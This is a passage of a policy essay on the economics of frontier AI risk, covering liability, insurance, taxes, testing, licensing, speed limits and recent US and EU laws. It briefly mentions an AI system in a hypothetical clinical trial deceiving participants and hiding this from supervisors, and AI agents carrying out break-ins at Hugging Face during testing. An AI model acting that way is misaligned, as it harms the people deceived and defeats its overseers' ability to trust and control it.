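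Strict liability also doesn't compensate victims if the developer has run out of money. Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for risking a catastrophe even when it doesn't happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the participants would split as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

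The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money. But the $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every such gamble leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover it.

US law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they resist awards many times larger than the harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that some precedents support large multiples.

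A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, a jury that put the chance of an attack on the whole internet at 10% would award ten times as much as one that put it at 1%. Weil replies that a regulator must make the same kind of estimate with less information, because it has to decide before the system has failed. This is a fair reply, although a regulator who guesses wrong can revise the rule, whereas a jury's award may already have bankrupted someone.

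Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and wants the formula to give the most weight to small accidents whose prevention would also prevent large ones. He also acknowledges that his remedy fails if no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe.

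Lawsuits cannot address some of the harm from racing between labs. A post for the Institute for Law & AI describes a lab whose advance leads its competitors to hurry. If one of them then causes an accident, no court would hold the first lab responsible.

Another proposal would make developers buy insurance against the harm they might cause. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous capabilities, and would bar a developer from releasing its model if it could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which he still recommended this, together with strict liability and punitive damages.

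Compulsory insurance can work very well or backfire, depending on whether the insurer can observe the developer's safety spending. Suppose the developer in the example must insure the full $950 billion of harm to others. If the insurer can observe the spending and sets the premium to match, the developer spends $4.6 billion on safety and pays a premium of about $1 billion. If the insurer can't observe it, spending more on safety doesn't lower the premium, so the developer considers only its own $50 billion loss. It then leaves a 2% risk, twice as high as when it had no insurance and could lose the whole company. When insurance makes the insured less careful in this way, it is called moral hazard.

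Even in the bad case, the insurer would have to charge $19 billion to cover its expected losses, and a developer facing that bill might not build the model. Shavell likewise argued that compulsory insurance discourages activities that aren't worth their risk but may make those who go ahead more careless. A simpler rule would require developers to own enough to pay for a disaster. Shavell objected that this shuts out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. In frontier AI, it would leave at most a few very large companies.

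Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others should have to pay the rest, in shares based on how risky each of them is. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which the surviving companies pay the claims of one that fails.

Suppose four developers have $100 billion each. After an accident, the victims could collect $350 billion instead of $50 billion. The developer that caused it still loses only its own $100 billion, so without pressure from the others it would still leave a 1% risk. Any improvement must come from the other three, which now stand to lose $300 billion if it causes an accident. If they could make it act like a single company with $400 billion to lose, it would spend $3.7 billion and leave a 0.25% risk.

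Friedman expects developers to inspect each other, share safety tools and agree on standards. But companies guard the details of how they train models, and rivals that meet to discuss limits on development might also agree to limit price competition. Friedman suggests exempting them from competition law, which would remove the legal obstacle but also take away a protection for the public. The scheme would also need a way to include foreign developers. Finally, a single disaster could bankrupt the whole industry.

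### How courts and legislatures stand in late 2026

Lawsuits against AI developers are multiplying. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private complaints in the same week and note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. The organization Tech Justice Law filed three of the private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

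Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to extend this protection to chatbots, and that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims against it.

Most of these suits concern harm to users. Suits over harm to outsiders are a better test of whether liability can correct an externality. One woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a plan for murdering her husband. If courts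 accept OpenAI's argument about duty, developers will owe little to the victims of their users, even when they have the money to pay damages.

People who fear a catastrophe would prefer to sue before it happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt this is possible. The advocacy group that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is in a stronger legal position, because it says it has already lost time and money as a result of the incident.

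Legislators are considering both expanding AI developers' liability and making it easier to defend against. Around the start of October, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Shavell noted that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by financial penalties, though criminal penalties are expensive to impose. Under an Ohio bill, a court would presume that a developer took reasonable care if a licensed private body had verified its model, unless the victim showed otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman support this approach in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. The presumption would reward verification, but it would also make it harder for victims to win compensation when the inspection was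 poor.

### What insurers will cover

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI losses by default because the policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of these clauses. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and the other two remove parts of that cover.

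Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and no replacement cover from insurers with full state approval. By November, the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have instead written AI cover into their policies.

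The AI exclusions do not show that insurers expect a catastrophe. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares them with the exclusions for hacking that insurers introduced twenty years ago, before a large cyber insurance market developed. The AI exclusions also mostly affect businesses that use AI, and a business without cover has more reason to choose a careful supplier. However, an uninsured business may be unable to pay the people it harms.

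Insurers' larger worry is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $20 million is enough to cover claims in more than 99% of years. If all 1,000 customers rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments.

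Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so the estimate may be optimistic. Even that amount would be a small fraction of the $950 billion in the example. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, because insurers cannot yet bear them. Those are the losses for which a frontier developer would be most responsible.

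For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest special arrangements, such as an insurer that the developers own jointly, or government support. Government support would compensate victims but move part of the cost to taxpayers, as the legal cap on nuclear operators' liability does.

### Why premiums reveal little about disasters

Supporters of insurance hope that premiums will reflect how dangerous each developer is. Premiums do this well for car accidents, which are common and limited in size. For rare disasters, premiums don't reflect most of the difference between developers, because insurers pay only up to the policy's limit. Suppose two developers each buy $1 billion of cover and each have a 1-in-200 yearly chance of an accident. One developer's accident would do $1 billion of damage and the other's $1 trillion. A fair premium is $5 million a year for both, although the second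 developer's expected harm is $5 billion a year.

As with the café's gas cylinders, insurers can learn little from years without an accident. A developer with a 1-in-200 yearly risk of an accident has a 90% chance of going twenty years without one, and a developer with a 1-in-2,000 risk has a 99% chance. Even a twenty-year record would barely help insurers tell the two apart, and no frontier model stays in use for that long.

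Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test models directly instead of waiting for claims. This would help with common failures, but when testing for the most dangerous capabilities, insurers would have the same problem as Anthropic, which said in February that its own tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

An insurer could still improve safety by inspecting its customers and refusing the careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists cases in which insurers did this, and others in which they underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that frontier AI needs a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covers only catastrophes. He does not expect one to form unless government requires developers to carry this cover, so even the private remedy he recommends would depend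 on government intervention.

### Competing on safety

Developers may also be careful because they want to protect their reputations. The State of AI reports that safety has helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors, and that one employee, Coxon, joined the company in 2026 for its safety reputation. He described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. The petition that more than 1,200 employees signed is further evidence that staff care about danger to outsiders, and a company is harmed when it loses its best researchers.

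Customers mostly reward the kind of safety that protects them. In a survey of 820 decision-makers in early 2026, 55% named reliability and false answers as a leading difficulty in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. These are harms to the buyers themselves. Trout argues that market pressure generally works best for accidents that hurt a product's customers and is weakest for catastrophes that hurt others.

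Investors have some reason to care about harm to outsiders, because it can lead to lawsuits and regulation. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI agents as an investment risk for this reason. But this pressure depends on the law, so weaker liability would reduce it. Share prices also cannot reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

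In the worked example, the $50 billion that an accident costs the developer already includes lost customers and staff, so reputation should not be counted again. That loss is why the developer spends $1.6 billion even without liability. A company with a more valuable reputation will spend more, but it will still ignore harm that its customers, staff and investors ignore.

Developers could also bind themselves through shared standards. Hadfield and Freedman point out that private bodies have often handled technical coordination well, as when American railways standardised time zones. They argue that such bodies work less well when members' interests conflict with the public's, because the companies are then judging themselves. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk. But Lawfare notes that the Forum has no legal authority,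 compulsory membership or government oversight, so a developer that dislikes its standards can leave.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued against relying on self-regulation in several pieces for the Brookings Institution, including *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. An earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, argues that without enforceable standards some companies will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the costs. But when AI executives offered in 2026 to help set standards, Wheeler urged the G7 governments to accept the offer and make the standards enforceable, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *G7 Should Accept AI Standards Offer, but Make It Enforceable*.

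Recent events support Wheeler's point about promises that become expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a clear example. Anthropic's later six-week delay shows that a company may also do more than it promised. But outsiders had no say in either decision and could not have enforced the original promise.

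## Choosing among taxes, liability rules, testing and limits on pace

Lawsuits, insurance and reputation leave outsiders bearing part of the risk from frontier AI. A government has several tools for reducing that risk. Each corrects a different part of the market failure and requires different information.

| Instrument | What it corrects | What government must know | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
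| Tax on risk | Developers ignore harm to others | How much risk each model leaves | The bill does not fall when the model gets safer |
| Liability | Developers ignore harm to others | Who caused the harm, and how much | The developer cannot pay, or victims cannot trace the harm |
| Disclosure | Outsiders do not know the risk | What to ask for, and whether the answers are true | Nobody acts on the reports |
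| Testing before release | Nobody knows the risk | Which tests reveal danger | The model behaves differently in use, or the test does harm |
| Licensing | Developers decide for everyone | How much risk is acceptable | It stops good models or approves bad ones |
| Approved private certifiers | Government lacks expertise | Which certifiers are strict | Developers pick the most lenient |
| Limits on pace | Rivals hurry each other, and safety work needs time | How fast safety knowledge is growing | Benefits arrive late, or rivals outside the rule overtake |

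In the earlier worked example, a model carries a 10% risk of a $1 trillion accident. If its developer had put the risk at 1%, tests that revealed the true figure would raise its safety spending from nothing to $1.6 billion, well short of the $4.6 billion that would be best for everyone. Testing and disclosure can correct the developer's estimate of the risk, but another policy is needed to give it a reason to consider harm to outsiders.

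### Charging developers for the risk they leave

An accident in the example costs outsiders $950 billion, so a Pigouvian tax would be $950 billion times the remaining risk. The developer would owe $95 billion if it spent nothing on safety, $19 billion if it spent its usual $1.6 billion, and $0.95 billion if it spent $4.6 billion. The tax and the developer's own exposure add up to the whole expected loss, so the developer spends $4.6 billion. The tax is due before any accident, so it also works on a company that could never pay $950 billion afterwards.

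The government's estimate of the risk doesn't have to be exact. If it were always half the true figure, the developer would spend about $4.0 billion and leave a 0.19% risk. If it were always double, the developer would spend $5.3 billion and leave a 0.05% risk. Society would be less than $0.3 billion worse off in either case.

An estimate that ignores the developer's safety work does far more damage. If developers paid a flat $19 billion tax on every model above a certain size, safety spending would no longer lower the tax, so a developer that went ahead would still spend $1.6 billion on safety and leave a 2% risk. The tax would stop some models altogether, but it would deter careful developers as much as careless ones.

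Developers themselves often cannot say whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so actual proposals tax things that are easier to measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe several:

- Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund.
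- Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.
- Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

None of these would charge a developer less for making its model less likely to cause a catastrophe. The Virginia tax can discourage electricity use, and the funds can distribute the gains from AI, which are separate aims. Faivre and Cen accept both aims and add a third, paying for regulators' staff and audits. They also cite Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that AI layoffs harm other businesses by cutting displaced workers' spending, which would justify a tax on automation. If that effect is large, job losses are less purely pecuniary than they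 look.

Taxes have practical advantages in the United States. Companies and tax authorities already have systems for paying and collecting them, and Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But even the scope of an electricity tax is unclear. Faivre and Cen ask whether it should cover the power used to produce search results that later help train a model. They also warn that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest. Taxing the electricity companies use encourages efficiency, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages them to predict their needs accurately, which spares local households from paying for power lines that nobody uses.

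### When to fix a price and when to fix a quantity

A tax sets a price and leaves the firm to choose how much of the taxed activity to do, while a standard sets the quantity directly. The economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better in his 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. He first showed that a regulator who knows all the costs and benefits can get the same result either way, so the choice matters only when the regulator is unsure of them.

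A hypothetical regulator wants developers to test each new model for about ten weeks. It expects the tenth week to cost a developer $10 million and each further week to cost $1 million more than the one before. The true cost of every week is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower than expected, and only the developer finds out which. The regulator can require ten weeks, or it can pay the developer $10 million for each week of testing. (Charging $10 million for each week skipped would have the same effect.) The table compares both options with what a fully informed regulator would choose.

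| Value of testing | Loss from requiring ten weeks | Loss from paying $10m a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every week prevents $10m of harm | $8m | $0 |
| The tenth week prevents $10m, and each further week prevents $3m less | $2m | $18m |

A developer that receives $10 million a week tests for fourteen weeks if testing is cheap and six if it is expensive. Those are the ideal lengths in the top row. In the bottom row, the ideal is eleven weeks if testing is cheap and nine if it is expensive, and a developer that stops at six misses some of the most valuable tests.

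Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″², where σ² is the variance of the uncertain cost, C″ is how fast the cost of another unit rises, and B″ is how fast the benefit of another unit changes, which is normally negative. In the bottom row this gives 16 × (−3 + 1) / 2, or −$16 million, the difference between the two losses. As Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) put it, the choice depends on the sign of the sum of the two slopes. A price is better if the benefit of another unit is fairly flat and its cost climbs steeply, and a quantity is better in the opposite case.

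For AI, Weitzman's reasoning favours prices where harm builds up evenly, as with water use, and firm limits where falling slightly short could be disastrous. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Paying airlines per flight would be efficient, but nobody would choose it, because too few planes would mean disaster.

The rule compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity. A tax that varies with the harm can work better than either, because it lets the developer use what it knows about costs. Suppose that safety in the worked example costs ten times as much as the government assumed when it wrote its rules.

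| Rule | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Everyone's loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100bn |
| Spend at least $4.6bn | $4.6bn | 6.3% | $68bn |
| Leave at most a 0.1% risk | $46bn | 0.1% | $47bn |
| Pay $950bn times the remaining risk | $23bn | 1% | $33bn |

The tax gives the best result, but the tax and the risk limit both require someone to measure the risk. The spending rule gives the worst result of the three, but enforcing it requires only an audit of spending. Weitzman described a similar problem with open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check that a mine has installed the right equipment. A government that cannot measure AI risk may likewise have to settle for checking that developers use particular safeguards.

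### Testing first and approving afterwards

Developers and regulators may also disagree about how dangerous an AI system is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a model with one developer, many identical households and two periods. The AI system is useful to the people who buy it but does an unknown amount of harm to everyone else, in proportion to the number of users. In the first period, the developer can release it to everybody or try it on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it does more harm. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it.

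The developer bears little or none of the harm to others, and it is more optimistic than society about how large that harm will be. For both reasons, it runs larger trials than it should and sometimes releases a system that does more harm than good.

A made-up case shows why approval and testing depend on each other. A service is worth $100 to each of a million users, and the developer collects all of it. The external harm is either $20 or $300 per user. The regulator puts the chance of the higher figure at 30%, so it expects $104 of harm per user. A trial on 10,000 people would show which figure is correct, at an expected net cost of only $40,000.

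| Rule | What happens | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer releases the service | −$4m |
| Approval without a trial | The regulator refuses | $0 |
| A trial without approval | The developer releases it whatever the trial shows | −$4m |
| A trial, then approval | The service goes ahead only if the harm is $20 | +$56m |

An approval requirement should be combined with a trial. Requiring approval without a trial blocks a service that is probably good, and the developer has no reason to use the trial's results unless it needs approval.

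Making a developer pay for harm afterwards would be enough if the developer shared the regulator's beliefs. But a developer that puts the chance of the higher harm at 5% expects to pay only $34 per user, so it releases the service to everyone at once. A tax charged in advance can use the regulator's estimate instead. However, Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right tax on a trial depends on the developer's beliefs, because an optimist will run a larger trial than a pessimist at the same tax rate, and if optimists were taxed more, every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

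In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to cap the size of the trial, then use the results to approve or refuse a wider release. This gives the ideal outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer cannot pay for large damages, whereas requiring payment after the harm fails in that case even if everyone agrees about the risk. The March 2025 version of the paper assumed that the developer suffered from the external harm as much as any household. The 2026 version also allows for a developer that suffers none of it, and recommends the same policy. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a limited trial.

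The best choice of policy depends heavily on whose beliefs about the harm are right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate of the harm, so an over-cautious regulator looks ideal in their model even when it rejects useful products. In the example, if the true chance of the higher harm were 5%, immediate release would be worth $66 million. Holding the trial first would still lose little of that value if it took a week, but it would lose much more if it delayed the service for years.

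The model also works better for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or misinformation, than for others. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, so having few users does not guarantee that the harm will be small. A trial also serves no purpose if the first release cannot be undone, as when somebody copies an AI system's files onto the internet. Guerreiro and colleagues find that in this case the regulator should decide at the start, approving the system only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

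### Waiting when the damage may be permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can switch back, but others cannot and suffer yearly damages that grow with the technology's power. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

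A sector should switch once the gain from doing so this year exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. In symbols, the condition is

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the chance of being stuck.

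In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Future amounts are discounted at 4%. The condition gives these figures for year 20, per $100 the old technology would produce.

| | Damage equal to the new technology's output | Damage twice its output |
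|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching this year | $12.75 | $12.75 |
| Chance of a disaster this year that leaves the sector stuck | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Cost of being stuck, now and in future | $5,000 | $13,050 |
| Expected cost | $10.50 | $27.50 |
| Best choice | Switch | Wait |

The second sector should wait until about year 29 to switch to the new technology. If that technology grew by 3.8% a year, the sector should wait until about year 38, although switching would then bring a much larger gain. The wait is longer because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, and because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. For the whole economy, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

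This result holds only if the damage is permanent in at least some sectors, grows with the technology's power and exceeds the technology's output. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner, though still gradually.

Private firms switch too early because they count only part of the damage. If a firm in the second sector bore half of it, its expected cost in year 20 would be $10.50, so it would already have switched. A tax of $17 would make it wait. The tax has to differ between sectors because the most harmful uses may also be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but good for the companies. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses could ensure that they come last, which a single tax rate for all sectors could not do. Acemoglu and Lensman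 compare such a ban with the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger just as fast when few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people learn by using AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can later stop using AI. Both assumptions are plausible. People discovered chatbots' everyday mistakes by using them, but wider use would reveal little about whether a future system could escape human control.

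The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. It therefore supports caution about where society uses AI, but has little bearing on how fast developers should build more capable models.

### Limits on how fast capabilities advance

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a speed limit that changes with the evidence. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale, and raises it when the news is good. Judging policies by their worst case suits a regulator that knows little about the firm.

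The limit works because the firm always wants to continue at least as much as society does. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it has probably seen something worrying, and society would want the delay too. The regulator therefore only has to stop it from going too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that this is the only policy of its kind that the regulator would never later want to abandon. That matters because a firm may ignore a limit that it expects the regulator to drop.

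The regulator still needs enough evidence of its own to set the limit sensibly. The model also includes only one firm and leaves out foreign rivals that could overtake that firm.

Limiting the pace of AI development gives safety researchers longer to work before each new level of capability arrives, but slowing down alone doesn't make a model safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into a part that builds up with every month a capable model is in use and a part that comes with each improvement in capability, however long the improvement takes. A slower pace adds to the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

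If safety research reduces the danger, government could require more of it without slowing capability research. In Gan's starting case, a lab puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as in the earlier model of three racing labs. Moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early on, reduces the chance to 51% and delays no new capability. Customers lose about two months' worth of service. Rules that also slow capability research reduce the chance by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of service.

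That result comes from one invented scenario and depends on how the lab already divides its computing power. If a lab uses more than about 64% of it for capability research, taking some from that research is the cheaper choice. Gan cites one frontier lab whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Enforcement would also be hard. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but an inspector would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research because some projects are both.

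### Licences, certifiers and the choice of whom to regulate

Licensing lets government refuse permission before a company trains or releases a model. Unlike a test of a finished product, it can cover what happens inside the company, where the 2026 break-ins began. The regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards keep risk within that limit. It can set requirements that are too weak and give false comfort, or so strict that only the largest companies can meet them.

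Government could instead approve private certifiers to check developers' work, as a bill in Ohio proposes. Private bodies can hire specialists more easily and update their methods faster than an agency can. But developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Suppose that, in the worked example, a strict certifier required $4.6 billion of safety spending and a lenient one required $2 billion. Choosing the lenient one would save the developer about $2 billion, after accounting for its own share of the extra risk, but would raise other people's expected loss by about $12 billion.

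The government would struggle to use the certifiers' records to tell the lenient one from the stricter one, because even the lenient certifier's models would avoid an accident 98.6% of the time. Insurers have the same problem with rare disasters. The government could reduce its reliance on these records by assigning certifiers to developers, so that a lenient certifier wins no extra business, and by having its own experts repeat some of the checks.

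Lawmakers must also decide whether a rule should apply to models or to companies. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in President Biden's order, is easy to state, but it misses smaller models that become just as capable as methods improve. Several newer laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a rule can cover a company's security, staff and the models it never releases. It can also miss a start-up that has a dangerous model and billions of dollars from investors but little revenue.

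### What current laws and bills do

The table sorts the main laws and the leading federal proposals by what they could do to a developer. A dash means the main provisions include nothing of that kind.

| Law or bill | How it informs | How it could block a model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | — | Developers that break the rules, up to $1m per violation |
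| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | — | Developers that break the rules, up to $1m for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | — | — |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Testing, incident reports and official evaluations | The European Commission can restrict sales | Developers that break the rules, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
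| Great American AI Act, a House proposal | Audits twice a year | — | — |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | — | Government could block unsafe models | Possibly developers that breach a duty of care |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | — | It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | — |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | — | — | Large AI companies, once, whatever their safety record |

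The three state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which helps victims trace harm and lets outsiders check a company's promises. A fine of $1 million may persuade a large company to file a report, but it is tiny compared with the $3 billion of extra safety spending that the developer in the worked example would rather avoid. The fines in California, New York and the EU are also penalties for breaking the rules rather than charges for harm, so a developer that files every report on time but still leaves a 2% risk pays nothing for that risk.

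Congress has considered many AI bills without agreeing on one. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in September, some of them meant to help the industry grow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven had left committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of the eleven would require developers of advanced AI to publish information, report incidents and accept outside audits.

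In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page proposal. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether people outside these companies would be safer depends on whether two federal audits a year would reveal more than the state rules they replaced.

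The Senate draft goes further. It combines a power to block models with a duty of care and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It comes closest of the federal proposals in the table to the approval stage that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Its duty of care could also make developers pay for harm, depending on who could sue and what the courts counted as reasonable care.

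For now, the EU has the strongest power of these governments because it can keep a model off a large market. But that power is weakest before a model goes on sale, because the AI Act largely exempts earlier research and testing. The Act may therefore not cover tests like the ones that led to the 2026 break-ins.

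## Weighing the ways government action can fail

Whichever instrument a government chooses, fallible officials have to write and enforce the rules. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised economists who call for government intervention because a market falls short of an ideal. He called this the nirvana approach and argued that economists should instead compare existing markets with existing governments.

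Demsetz mainly criticized Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention, so government or another non-profit body should pay for research. Demsetz replied that examining only the market cannot show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this one-sided examination to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and gives the prize to the second.

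Suppose officials misjudge the danger in the earlier worked example and require the developer to spend $8 billion on safety, which is more than the best amount. The table adds everyone's expected loss to the safety spending.

| Accident risk before any safety spending | No rule | Ideal rule | Rule requiring $8bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21.6bn | $5.6bn | $8.0bn |
| 1% | $10.0bn | $3.3bn | $8.0bn |
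| 0.1% | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | $8.0bn |

If the risk starts at 10%, even this clumsy rule is far better than none. At 1%, the rule gains $2 billion of a possible $6.7 billion, and a rule requiring $12 billion of spending would be worse than no rule, although the market failure would be just as real. At 0.1%, spending nothing is best for everyone, so any required spending is wasted.

Demsetz also warned against treating every remaining risk as a failure. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth. Removing the last 0.1% of accident risk in the worked example would also cost more than it is worth.

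Demsetz's argument applies equally to opponents of regulation. A list of government mistakes does not show that the market would do better, because it leaves out the market's mistakes. His argument also does not imply that every policy will fail (Conversable Economist, 2021).

### What regulators do not know

Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect it in time to use it. Prices convey much of this knowledge instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. A regulator of frontier AI has a similar problem to the planner's. A developer's engineers know which tests they skipped and which results worried them, while an official may not find out until months later, if ever.

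Governments also struggle to hire people who can judge developers' claims. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that private employers can pay many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

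However, Hayek's argument relies on prices to carry knowledge, and no price reflects the harm a developer does to outsiders. A company may have little reason to reduce a danger even when its engineers fully understand it. Developers also know less than the argument requires. OpenAI, for example, noticed its agents' break-in only after Hugging Face announced it.

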